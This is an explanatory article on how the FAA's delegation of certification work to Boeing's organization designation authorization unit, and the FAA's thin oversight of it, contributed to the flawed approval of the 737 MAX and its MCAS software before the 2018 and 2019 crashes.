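# How Boeing's delegated safety authority weakened before the 737 MAX crashes

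## The two crashes and the FAA's use of company employees

The Boeing 737 MAX is a short- to medium-range passenger jet and the fourth generation of the 737, whose first model won US approval in 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and oversees manufacturers in the United States, approved the first MAX model on 8 March 2017. Two of the new aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

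Boeing employees made some of the decisions behind that approval on the FAA's behalf. US law lets the agency delegate parts of its work to private people and companies. The FAA gave Boeing an organization designation authorization (ODA), which permits a company to do specified certification work for the agency. The Boeing employees who did this work, called authorized representatives, formed the company's ODA unit and judged Boeing's designs for the FAA. After the crashes, investigators in Congress and the Transportation Department asked whether these employees were independent enough, and whether the FAA knew enough about what the employees were approving.

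### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). This sensor is a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the aircraft has one on each side. The replacement was a refurbished unit from an older 737.

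On the 90-minute flight to Jakarta that followed, the new sensor gave a false reading, and flight-control software began pushing the nose down against the pilots. A third pilot, who happened to be in the jump seat, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the control the software was moving. They landed safely. The captain recorded in the maintenance log the warnings he had seen, but did not mention the switches.

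The aircraft left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang on 29 October 2018 as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew. The sensor was still giving false readings, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it amid multiple alarms. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. An Indonesian diver died during the recovery.

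The MAX kept flying after the first crash. On 7 November the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that gave crews a procedure for a stabilizer that moves when nobody has commanded it, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi in an aircraft with no known faults. Soon after takeoff its left angle-of-attack sensor also began to give false readings. The software pushed the nose down four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. Three days later the FAA grounded the MAX in the United States.

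The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control computer. The MAX's engines differ in size and position from those of earlier 737s, and Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older models, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Boeing intended MCAS to act only rarely, when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was so abnormally high that the wing might stall and lose lift. MCAS would then move the horizontal stabilizer, the small movable wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. But it relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor falsely registered a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. The pilots could trim the nose back up, but MCAS would then reset and, if the false reading continued, push the nose down again. In its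 review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands after a reset first among the safety issues. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more aggressive during development, and what the FAA learned about that change became a central question for investigators.

The House committee's staff also set out a case against the airlines. Photographs that supposedly documented the sensor repair on the Lion Air aircraft showed a different aircraft. A whistleblower alleged that Ethiopian Airlines staff had opened the maintenance records the day after the crash, when they should have been sealed. The first officer on flight 302 had only 207 hours on 737s, though the captains of both flights had more than 5,000. Poor maintenance may well explain why the Lion Air aircraft had a bad sensor, but not why one bad sensor could make the software counteract the crew.

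### Who investigated

Most of the public evidence on Boeing's authorized representatives comes from five bodies.

- In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review delivered its findings on the certification of the flight control system. The FAA had chartered it. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities.
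- In January 2020 five aviation and safety experts, whom Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao had selected, published the Department of Transportation Special Committee's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), a review of the FAA's certification process as a whole.
- In June 2020 the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office that audits the department and its agencies, issued a timeline of the certification without recommendations. A second report, with 14 recommendations, followed in February 2021. Chao had ordered the audit on 19 March 2019, nine days after the second crash, as the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records.
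- In September 2020 the majority (Democratic) staff of the House transportation committee finished an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.
- In December 2021 the Democratic staff of the Senate's commerce committee published the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), built on the accounts of seven named engineers and managers with experience at the FAA, Boeing and GE.

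These bodies had different jobs, which affects how their conclusions should be read. The special committee called its approach collaborative and said its task was not to find fault, so its mild criticism is weak evidence that there was little to criticize. The House staff had the largest collection of internal documents but wrote for one party's committee leadership. The Senate staff relied on people who had come forward because they thought something was wrong. The international panel had technical depth but a narrow remit, and its members did not have to agree on their recommendations. The inquiries agree on many of the underlying facts but differ on how much of the blame belongs to delegation itself.

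### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Federal law (49 U.S.C. 44704) tells the head of the agency, the Administrator, to issue one on finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the FAA's minimum standards. As the Department of Transportation Special Committee describes the process, it runs roughly as follows, though some of the steps overlap in practice:

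1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on its proposed design and applies for a certificate.
2. The FAA establishes which rules the design has to meet. This set of rules is the "certification basis".
3. The manufacturer submits certification plans, which list the reviews, tests and inspections it will use to show that the design meets those rules. The FAA decides which pieces of work to keep for its own staff (retained items) and which to delegate.
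4. Inspectors check that the parts and test set-ups match the design data.
5. The manufacturer shows compliance. It does the analysis, runs the laboratory and flight tests, and finally signs a statement that the design meets every applicable requirement.
6. The FAA, or someone to whom it has delegated the decision, makes a finding of compliance: an official decision that the design meets a given rule.
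7. The FAA carries out flight tests of its own, to verify the manufacturer's data and assess how the aircraft flies.
8. A final board confirms that every element of the plan is complete, and the FAA issues the certificate.

Certifying the MAX took five years. Boeing applied in 2012, and the certification basis was in place by February 2014. The FAA accepted the detailed certification plans in November 2016, when Boeing had already been flight-testing for most of a year, and issued the certificate four months later. It was an amended version of the existing 737 certificate. An amendment lets the FAA focus on the parts of a design that have changed and the areas those changes affect, without re-examining the rest, which it has already approved.

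The manufacturer must always show compliance (step 5), and the FAA is always responsible for finding compliance (step 6), but the person who makes the finding need not work for the FAA. At a company with an ODA, one engineer can assemble the evidence that a system is safe, and a colleague acting as an authorized representative can accept it on the FAA's behalf.

Representatives cannot make some decisions, which the special committee calls inherently governmental functions. It lists departures from FAA policy, unproven technologies, exemptions from the rules and "special conditions", which are extra rules that the FAA writes for novel design features.

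### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA says in its guide to the program that it lacks the resources to keep up with an expanding industry, and that delegating routine tasks frees its staff for safety-critical questions and new technology. At the time of the special committee's review, there were about 7,500 designees (private people and organizations with delegated authority) and about 1,340 staff in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service. The comparison is rough because a designee may spend much of the week on other work. Still, the FAA could not have taken back all the delegated work without a much larger budget.

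The other reason the FAA uses company employees is their expertise. Certification experts in both the FAA and industry told the special committee that a system run entirely by government staff would fall behind, because engineers who leave industry for the regulator gradually lose touch with the latest technology. This is plausible, though it is the opinion of people who run the system, and the committee did not present it as a measured result. But if the manufacturer's engineers understand a system better than the FAA does because they work on it every day, the FAA depends on them to say when it has changed.

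Congress wrote delegation into the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, and Boeing employees were already approving some of the work on the 707 in the 1950s. Canada's and Europe's regulators also use forms of delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, most of whose participating authorities were foreign, described it as common practice among most of the world's civil aviation authorities, but stressed that the regulator must keep overseeing the people it delegates to. In the United States, there was political pressure to delegate more. In 2018, the year of the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to make progress towards "full utilization" of delegation.

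### The legal basis

Section 44702(d) of title 49 of the United States Code, in *Issuance of certificates*, allows the FAA Administrator to delegate work to "a qualified private person" or to an employee under that person's supervision. The delegation can cover matters related to the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires, and even the issuing of the certificate. On paper, the FAA keeps control, because it can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. It can also reconsider a designee's decision on its own initiative, and must change the decision if it finds it unreasonable or unwarranted.

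There is more disagreement over how much of the finding of compliance the FAA may properly leave to others. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the FAA was not liable for an accident that killed 124 of the 135 people on board a Boeing 707, which the agency had certified although the design did not meet the standards. The court reasoned that the FAA has discretion over how closely it reviews a manufacturer's data. The FAA has since cited that discretion to justify deciding how involved its staff or its designees will be in a project. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff accept the ruling but object to how the agency uses it. They argue that the case settles whether people can sue the government for damages and does not change the FAA's statutory duty to determine that a design complies. That distinction seems right, because the FAA can be immune from lawsuits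 over a poor review and still have a duty to review designs properly.

Subpart D of part 183 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), contains the detailed rules for companies. A company that wants an ODA must show that it has the facilities, staff and experience for the work. It also needs an FAA-approved procedures manual, which specifies what the ODA unit may do and how. No member of the unit may issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself.

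Section 183.57 requires the company to follow the manual, cooperate with FAA oversight, and tell the FAA within 48 hours of any change that could affect its ability to meet the rules. The company must also give the representatives "sufficient authority to perform the authorized functions" and ensure that "no conflicting non-ODA Unit duties or other interference" affects how they perform those functions. The reference to conflicting duties covers engineers whose ordinary jobs conflict with their FAA work. "Other interference" is wider, and the FAA reads the clause as a broad prohibition in its notice *N 8100.19*.

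The wording on interference is strong, but it is addressed to the company. Subpart D does not define interference or require the manual to give individual representatives a way to report it to the FAA. It does require periodic audits of the ODA unit, but the company conducts them itself. The company therefore has the first duty to protect the representatives, even though it also has a commercial reason to pressure them. As a backstop, the FAA may inspect the company's facilities and records at any time, and may suspend or end the authorization for any reason.

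## Who appointed, paid and supervised the authorized representatives

A 2005 regulation makes companies responsible for protecting their representatives from interference. Before then, the FAA relied at Boeing mainly on designated engineering representatives, engineers it appointed individually to approve work on its behalf. Boeing paid them, but they answered to the FAA for their approvals. Under the new system, Boeing continued to pay the representatives and took over most of the FAA's role in appointing and supervising them.

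### From individual appointments to a company unit

Each designated engineering representative had a regular contact at the FAA who oversaw the work, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The Seattle Times investigation *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (Gates and Baker, 2019) quotes an engineer who spent long periods in this role at Boeing and later served there as an authorized representative. He now works as a designated engineering representative for smaller companies that have no ODA. When he is unsure how to show compliance, he calls his FAA adviser, and the FAA audits his work each year before renewing his authority.

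The FAA chose each designee but did not necessarily check each approval. It could examine a designee's test data and analysis thoroughly, spot-check a few calculations or accept the report at face value, according to the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011).

The FAA created the ODA program in 2005, and the move to it was complete by November 2009. The program merged several older kinds of company delegation, the first dating from 1956. The FAA also expected many individual designees at large manufacturers to give up that status to join their employer's ODA unit. Across the industry, the number of designated engineering representatives fell from 2,725 in May 2004 to 2,052 in November 2010. Gates and Baker date the change at Boeing to 2004, slightly before the FAA created the program. Boeing's earlier experience as a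 delegated organization may explain the difference.

Under the older forms of company delegation, the FAA approved each appointment. Under the ODA program, it approved the company's selection process instead, and the company chose its own representatives. FAA policy called for a two-year period before a company could do this, but the agency could shorten it for a company that had shown it was capable. Because of its experience, Boeing appointed and managed its own representatives, who numbered about 1,500, with minimal FAA involvement.

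The FAA also did not keep track of everyone acting on its behalf. When the Department of Transportation OIG visited five of the agency's certification offices, only three were checking candidates against a database of designees' past performance. One office tracked representatives by name, while others did not track them at all. An engineer with a poor record as an individual designee could therefore join a company's ODA unit without the local FAA office noticing.

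| | Designated engineering representative at Boeing | Authorized representative at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed them | The FAA | Boeing, through a selection process the FAA had approved |
| Who paid them | Boeing | Boeing |
| Who promoted them in their company jobs | Boeing | Boeing |
| Who supervised their work for the FAA | A contact at the FAA | Boeing managers |
| Who could remove them from the FAA role | The FAA | Boeing or the FAA |

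Boeing paid its designees under both systems, but the change also gave it control over their appointments. Having employees check their own company's work cannot by itself explain what changed, because designated engineering representatives under the earlier system also had reason to worry about pleasing a Boeing manager. But they had a relationship with the FAA as well, and it could end their appointments if their work was poor.

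Boeing also judged how well the representatives did their work for the FAA. One version of its ODA manual, which Gates and Baker obtained, assessed them partly on "completing their duties in a timely and cooperative manner." Cooperation is an awkward standard for people whose job includes refusing to approve things, particularly when a company manager decides who meets it. Boeing has since reorganized the unit, but an expert panel found that management could still control representatives' salaries and furlough rankings, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024).

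### The route from a representative to the FAA

The FAA put company managers between itself and the representatives to limit enquiries from Boeing's designees. Its technical experts were receiving a large number of them, and the agency wanted to manage its oversight resources better. Under the ODA, Boeing management and a group of advisers within the unit would collect certification issues and pass them to the FAA in a more orderly way.

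Suppose that a representative reviewing a system came to doubt its safety analysis. The concern then had to get through four stages, and could stop at any of them:

1. **The representative.** No specific rule required representatives to report concerns to the FAA. Someone who took a narrow view of the job could decide that the design met the written requirements and leave it there.
2. **Colleagues in the ODA unit.** Boeing's procedures told representatives to try to solve a problem inside the ODA before involving the FAA's experts. Colleagues could explain the concern away. The House committee found that this happened on the MAX when a representative asked how false angle-of-attack data would affect MCAS.
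3. **Advisers and managers.** They decided what to send on. They could honestly conclude that an issue was settled, or too small to trouble the FAA with, and the agency would have no way of knowing that they had made that choice.
4. **The Boeing oversight office.** This was the FAA's office in Seattle for supervising Boeing's ODA. Its engineers could act only on what they received, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought they might have been too little involved in the work to have the technical insight to assess compliance.

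Boeing's internal guidelines let representatives contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, and only to better understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented. A representative could ask how a recognized test method worked, but the guidelines did not provide for contacting the FAA to report that the method missed a danger or that a manager was pushing for the wrong answer. Representatives had to submit a summary of any permitted conversation to the ODA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that these layers might prevent representatives from communicating concerns freely, and recommended that they be able to contact the FAA directly without fear of reprisal.

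Representatives who were worried about their workload or about pressure from managers were supposed to report first to an administrator who was a more senior Boeing manager, according to the manual that Gates and Baker saw.

The FAA disputed this account, telling Gates and Baker that representatives interacted frequently with its staff and could raise concerns directly. The engineer who had worked under both systems said the FAA never even talked to the representatives, but he was probably exaggerating, since Boeing's own guidelines allowed some contact. Even so, frequent conversations about test methods would not show that representatives felt free to raise other matters. On that question, the international panel's finding deserves more weight than either statement because its members had reviewed Boeing's manual and procedures.

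Two other features of Boeing's ODA manual further weakened communication between its representatives and the FAA. The manual referred readers to other internal procedures, while other companies had a single self-contained manual. It also barred representatives from signing recommendations to approve flight-test reports when the FAA had kept the approval decision for itself. Representatives at other companies did sign such recommendations. At Boeing, the FAA made these decisions without a formal opinion from the representative who knew the data.

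In a February 2016 email, one authorized representative complained that some Boeing groups explained in detail how they planned to get through testing to certification, while others gave no detail. The representative had "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting (or rejecting)", according to the House committee.

The FAA let employees of Boeing, the company it was regulating, judge which questions were routine and which needed its specialists. It was reasonable to protect the specialists' time, but the FAA could have done that by having its own staff make the judgment, though it would have had to spend more on salaries.

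### The vice president in charge of the unit

A lead administrator headed the ODA unit. The Department of Transportation OIG describes an ODA administrator as the company employee with overall responsibility for the ODA and its representatives. During the development and certification of the MAX, the lead administrator was Elizabeth Pasztor, who held the post as part of her job as vice president of safety, security and compliance at Boeing Commercial Airplanes, the company's airliner division.

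A vice president can stand up to a program manager in a way that a mid-level engineer cannot, which is one reason to give the job to an executive. Pasztor's department also dealt with safety and compliance, not sales or production. But she was still an officer of the company that wanted the certificate. If a representative and a program manager disagreed, the most senior person in the FAA's line of delegated authority worked for the same employer as both of them. This objection to the post applies regardless of how Pasztor did the job. By 2015, the FAA had seen enough of a problem to get Boeing to agree, in a legal settlement, that the holders of the top two ODA positions would not advocate for the company.

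The same overlap could occur much lower in the company. The inspector general's 2021 audit confirmed cases in which an engineer had worked on a design and then approved it as a representative, World of Aviation reported. A federal rule prohibits conflicting duties, but the FAA's ODA program did not prevent such overlaps, according to the trade publication AIN's account of the audit (2021). The Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the process and structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure adequate independence. The FAA had alleged in an enforcement case, which Boeing paid to settle, that the company structured its ODA improperly, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

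Boeing's ODA staff also helped shape policy on delegation. In 2012 a committee advised the FAA to delegate more. Its co-chairs were Ali Bahrami, an FAA manager, and Christine Thompson, Boeing's lead ODA project administrator advisor. According to Gates and Baker, the committee envisioned a "Certified Design Organization", a company whose employees would certify its designs without acting for the FAA. This would have removed even the formal distinction between a Boeing engineer and an FAA representative, but the FAA had not put it into practice when the MAX crashed.

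### What the older check was worth

The engineer who had worked under both systems told Gates and Baker that there was "nothing inherently wrong" with delegation provided the FAA kept oversight. He said designated engineering representatives knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide matters with integrity, as the FAA would. Under the ODA, he said, that check "is no longer there," and a representative whose decisions pleased the company would keep the job.

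His account is limited as evidence because he was anonymous and the threat he describes was probably strongest for consultants like him. A consultant who lost an FAA appointment might have had no other work, but a Boeing employee might have gone back to ordinary engineering. None of the people Gates and Baker interviewed had worked on certifying MCAS. Another representative, Fred Stong, told them that nobody would ever have dared to pressure him during his career.

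John Goglia, a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board, and John Cox, formerly the top safety official of the Air Line Pilots Association, shared the engineer's preference for the older system. Cox thought that engineers working for the FAA should have a direct technical contact there. A former representative on the MAX proposed keeping the same Boeing engineers in the role but having the FAA choose and oversee them.

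Changing whom the representatives report to would answer the usual objection about cost, because the engineers would go on doing the same work at Boeing's expense and the FAA would need far fewer new employees than if it took all the delegated work back. Daniel Elwell, then the acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that taking it all back would require roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA would still have to pay for some additional staff. Its Boeing oversight office had 24 engineers for about 1,500 representatives, or more than 60 each, and those engineers also had certification work of their own. Without more staff, the FAA would soon have faced the large number of enquiries that the buffer was there to prevent.

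### Removing a representative

The check that the engineer described depended on the FAA's willingness to use its power to end an appointment. The House committee found that the agency seldom used that power and that the process could be long and difficult.

In one court case the committee cites, the FAA became concerned in 1997 about the work of Randy Steenholdt, a designated engineering representative. It eventually found that he had exceeded his authority in approving repairs to an aircraft and that some of his other work was poor. But the FAA took more than three years to refuse to renew his appointment, with effect from 1 January 2001. Steenholdt challenged the decision in a federal appeals court, which decided the case in January 2003.

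All three removals that the committee describes involved people appointed individually under the older system. They show that the FAA was slow to act against designees long before the ODA existed, and they suggest that the threat of removal was a weaker check than the engineer remembered. The threat may still have influenced designees who never risked removal, especially as the FAA had to renew their authority each year.

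Under the ODA, the manufacturer also became a party to disputes between the FAA and a representative. The Department of Transportation OIG describes a case at an unnamed manufacturer in which FAA engineers questioned a representative's integrity. He had found that an aircraft complied with fuel system rules, while ignoring wording that, in their view, made it clear that the aircraft did not. The engineers insisted that the manufacturer remove his authority. The manufacturer disagreed, and temporarily suspended him only after nearly a year of discussion. During that time, he continued to approve certification data for the FAA. The FAA permanently removed him only after the OIG's auditors had visited.

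A manufacturer also promoted a former designated engineering representative to a first-level management post in its ODA, although the FAA had noted in its records that he consistently lacked integrity and should never again act for the agency. FAA engineers told the auditors that the company hoped to make him its ODA administrator eventually, but it had not done so by January 2011. When a manufacturer consulted the FAA about filling a key ODA position, FAA managers approved the candidate who had drawn the most objections from their engineers.

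Mike Levenson, a contractor who was a representative at Boeing for five years, told Gates and Baker that he certified more than 500 repairs and declined to certify three. The third time, in June 2013, his manager told him to find a way to show compliance or lose his contract. Levenson did more work on the repair and consulted colleagues, but still could not approve it. He said Boeing dismissed him the day after he reported this. Boeing declined to comment on individual cases. The FAA had no record of a complaint, and Levenson acknowledged that he had spoken to the agency but had not filed a formal one. If his account is right, Boeing could end a representative's work for the FAA within a day for refusing an approval, much faster than the FAA could act in the fuel-system case, where it needed most of a year to get a manufacturer to suspend a representative who had granted one.

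### What the ODA rules did protect

The representatives were Boeing employees, but when they performed a delegated function, they were legally distinct from the company and acted independently of it. An FAA order required companies to let them perform these functions without undue pressure, meaning company pressure or interference that could affect their decisions for the FAA. The agency also required regular training for representatives, and Boeing's managers were supposed to take a course on undue pressure.

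The ODA gave the FAA more power in one respect. Most breaches of a company's procedures manual, which had not been violations of the regulations under earlier forms of company delegation, became violations that could lead to civil penalties. The Boeing oversight office could also interview representatives itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review records that such interviews led to a formal finding about undue pressure and a corrective action.

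The law required representatives to be independent, and the FAA could punish a company that interfered with them, but an individual representative in a dispute with Boeing had no superior outside the company and no open line of communication with the FAA. The protections depended on the agency discovering interference, usually afterwards, by examining the organization. FAA policy called for one supervisory visit to each company a year and a fuller technical audit every two years. Many of the engineers responsible for following up on the findings were new to enforcement. Some told the Department of Transportation OIG that they had never been trained in it, and one believed it was not part of his job under the ODA.

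## How approval of the 737 MAX passed from the FAA to Boeing

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 items in the MAX certification project to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which took these figures from a certification timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. But the OIG found in its 2021 audit that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. That process allowed the FAA to keep any items it considered risky and to change those decisions later.

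### How the FAA chose what to keep

Under the ODA program, the FAA was supposed to delegate approval of designs that were well understood, non-critical or low-risk. So it had to estimate the risk of each part of the aircraft early in the project, while Boeing was still designing it. On the MAX, the agency considered how critical the relevant rules were, how earlier 737s had performed in service, how well Boeing had done on past projects, and the views of its own technical specialists.

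The FAA could later delegate work it had initially kept for itself if it grew more comfortable with the design and testing. On large projects, it usually delegated more as the work went on.

Much of what the FAA knew about the risks came from Boeing. The agency relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes from earlier models were significant, according to Gates's account of the 2021 audit, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (2021). Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing officials mentioned the software at meetings with the agency in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the larger engines and other differences. Boeing's application listed 12 significant changes. A longer nose-gear strut and a reshaped tailcone had separate entries, while MCAS came under a general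 entry for system revisions.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not determine how anyone chose which items to present to the Boeing oversight office. Regulators in other countries have published guidelines that typically call for companies to present anything that is critical, is novel, or has caused trouble before. The panel thought MCAS should have counted as novel because it differed in important ways from an earlier version on a Boeing tanker. Without such guidelines, the FAA's choice of what to keep rather than delegate depended heavily on how the applicant described its own design, and an applicant has an obvious reason to describe a change as minor.

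### What the figures count

The 87 "tasks" and 91 "activities" counted by the House committee were almost certainly all certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance. Fierce Electronics, reporting on the 2021 audit, gives the same final share, 87 percent, and mentions the plans for the flight controls and the stabilizer among the delegated work. Both totals are also close to another official count, of 93 detailed certification plans.

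The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that the FAA initially delegated about 40 percent of the certification plans. Other counts put the initial share at 38 percent (35 of 93 plans) and 32 percent (28 of 87). The most likely explanation for the difference is that the investigators counted the same kind of document from slightly different lists or at slightly different dates. The panel recorded that the FAA later delegated plans it had first kept, but it gave no final percentage to compare with the inspector general's 87 percent, which describes the end of the process.

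The number of plans the FAA kept fell from 59 to 12. Unless Boeing merged or dropped some, at least 47 passed to the company, about four-fifths of the original 59.

These percentages count a plan for a minor system the same as the plan for the flight controls, so they do not measure how much of the aircraft's safety Boeing was judging. Whoever accepts a plan agrees that the proposed tests and analyses will be enough, and someone must later review the results and make the findings of compliance. The FAA delegated a great deal of both tasks on the MAX, so for much of the aircraft, Boeing employees decided what evidence the company would need and then whether it had produced that evidence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think the FAA commonly let companies accept their own certification plans, though it had not studied other ODAs exhaustively.

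### The case for delegating so much

The 87 percent figure was not extreme by industry standards. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data in the House committee's report. An "activity" may be a smaller unit than a plan, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that heavy delegation was normal. The Joint Authorities Technical Review valued delegation as a source of expertise and concluded that even a great deal of it "does not in itself compromise safety", provided that the FAA stays involved and supervises the work properly.

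Delegation also helps the FAA handle the volume of work. Certifying the MAX produced many long documents, and Boeing had several other aircraft programs. FAA (2015), a draft set of recommendations on the agency's certification work, warned that industry expands and contracts much faster than the FAA could with its existing structure. A manufacturer that starts a new aircraft can appoint more representatives, whereas the FAA has to get funding and then hire engineers.

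Defenders of the system could also point to an excellent safety record. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger fatality, while the country had more than 10 million commercial flights a year. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA reported in a fact sheet that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years.

This record is good evidence that flying can be very safe under some form of delegation, since the FAA delegated work throughout those years. It is much weaker evidence for the ODA, because many of the aircraft in service had been approved before Boeing moved to the new system in 2009, and because the record also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. It also leaves out the MAX crashes, because neither airline was American. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, Elwell, the FAA's acting head,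 could still tell foreign regulators that there had been "one fatality in 10 years". By then the agency had grounded two Boeing models developed under the ODA, the 787 (in 2013, after battery fires) and the MAX. The House committee did not attribute all of either aircraft's problems to the ODA, but it thought the safety record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

In a survey that ended in February 2020, 54 percent of respondents in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service said the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately. The survey is a poor guide to staff opinion in 2016, because only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organization replied and the crashes may have changed some minds.

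### The MCAS safety documents

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA at first kept approval of the system safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. By 2016 the FAA had also delegated approval of the flight-control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS. By the agency's own principle of delegating low-risk, well-understood work, its first decision was right, because software that can move the stabilizer without a command from the pilot is not low-risk, and the version Boeing put on the MAX was not well understood.

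Before the FAA delegates a retained item because it is comfortable with the design, it needs to understand that design. Boeing did not update the certification plans when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, so the plans delegated to the company still described a milder version of the system. The description of MCAS was also hard to piece together because it was split among several documents, and many of the MAX documents were revisions of ones for the previous generation of 737s. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that an FAA engineer could not have learned some key details from this material, such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabilizer.

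The agency also received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, and it came too late to influence the design, when the FAA was about to authorize official flight tests. The full analysis, including important assumptions, was in Boeing's internal coordination sheets. Even if the FAA had not delegated the MCAS documents to Boeing, one of its engineers would have had to notice what was missing and ask for it. But an engineer who had to make the finding personally would have had more reason to ask than one who had delegated it.

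Accounts differ on why the FAA handed over so much of the approval work it had first kept. The official explanation is that the agency's assessment of the risks evolved and it grew more confident. But several FAA technical experts said in interviews that managers prodded them to speed up as the work went on, according to *Delegated to Boeing*, a news report copied to a pilots' forum. The MAX was then nine months behind its rival, the Airbus A320neo. The Joint Authorities Technical Review seems to have suspected a staff shortage, because it recommended enough staff that a lack of experienced engineers would not limit the FAA's decisions to retain work. These explanations are compatible, since an overworked office will more easily become comfortable with a design. The published evidence does not show which mattered most for the MCAS documents.

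### A "crisis in confidence"

Some of Boeing's representatives also doubted that the FAA understood the plans it was accepting. One of them wrote the email of 25 February 2016 complaining about how little detail some Boeing groups gave. The email was about the type inspection authorization, the document that allows the FAA's official inspections and flight tests to begin. The agency also received the summary of MCAS hazards at this stage.

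Boeing could still change the aircraft after that authorization, and the representative did not know how to tell an acceptable change from an unacceptable one. As a result, there was "no confidence that ARs [authorized representatives] are doing the right thing" when they agreed to Boeing's proposals. The email called this a "crisis in confidence".

The FAA did not necessarily control the work it had kept, although the delegation figures imply that it did. If a plan contained almost no detail, the FAA could review and accept it without knowing what Boeing was going to do. The representatives who might have supplied the missing detail were unsure of the rules. The email gives only one person's view of the program, but the writer was in a good position to judge, and the international panel later found a similar lack of detail in the MCAS documents.

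### Twenty-four engineers for 1,500 representatives

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff when the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined it in 2019. Of these, 24 were engineers, 18 at working level and six senior. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives acting on the FAA's behalf.

| Staff in the Boeing oversight office | Number | Boeing representatives for each |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 45 | 33 |
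| Engineers | 24 | 63 |
| Senior engineers | 6 | 250 |

Staff numbers differ slightly between sources, but not enough to matter. The inspector general's 2020 timeline lists 42 staff, including 23 engineers and three inspectors; the rest were project managers and support staff. That is 65 representatives for each engineer. The 2021 audit lists 47 staff, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers, as Gates reported.

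The ratios are a crude measure of oversight. They exaggerate the problem in one way, by including representatives who did not approve designs. Of the 1,399 representatives Boeing had in early 2020, 395 worked in manufacturing, which leaves 1,004, or about 42 for each of the 24 engineers. Other FAA staff also worked on the MAX, including test pilots and the specialists who set pilot training requirements.

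In other ways, the ratios overstate the office's strength. Its engineers also had certification work, so they could spend only part of their time on oversight. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programs. Some were new engineers with little airworthiness experience. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish how many of the 18 working-level engineers were beginners, but noted that senior colleagues would have to spend time training them.

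The amount of work sent to the FAA matters more than the number of people sending it. Draft slides on the FAA's website (2023) include Boeing's forecast of how many certification documents it would submit that needed an FAA response. Boeing expected to send 560 in the first quarter of 2015 and 775 in the last quarter of 2016, when the FAA was accepting the MAX's detailed plans. If the office had 24 engineers then, each would have had about 32 documents that quarter, or one every two working days. Some would have been short, but others could have been safety analyses for whole systems. The forecast did not include oversight work. It covered all of Boeing's programs and may have been too high, particularly since Boeing wanted more delegation and had little reason to underestimate the FAA's workload.

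It is also unclear how many engineers would have been enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said only that 24 "may not be sufficient", and the FAA had no good way to work out the number.

### What the inspections caught

The inspector general's office had already criticized how the FAA staffed its oversight in an October 2015 report, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*. The agency used a model to estimate its overall staffing needs but had no comprehensive process for deciding how many people it needed to oversee ODAs.

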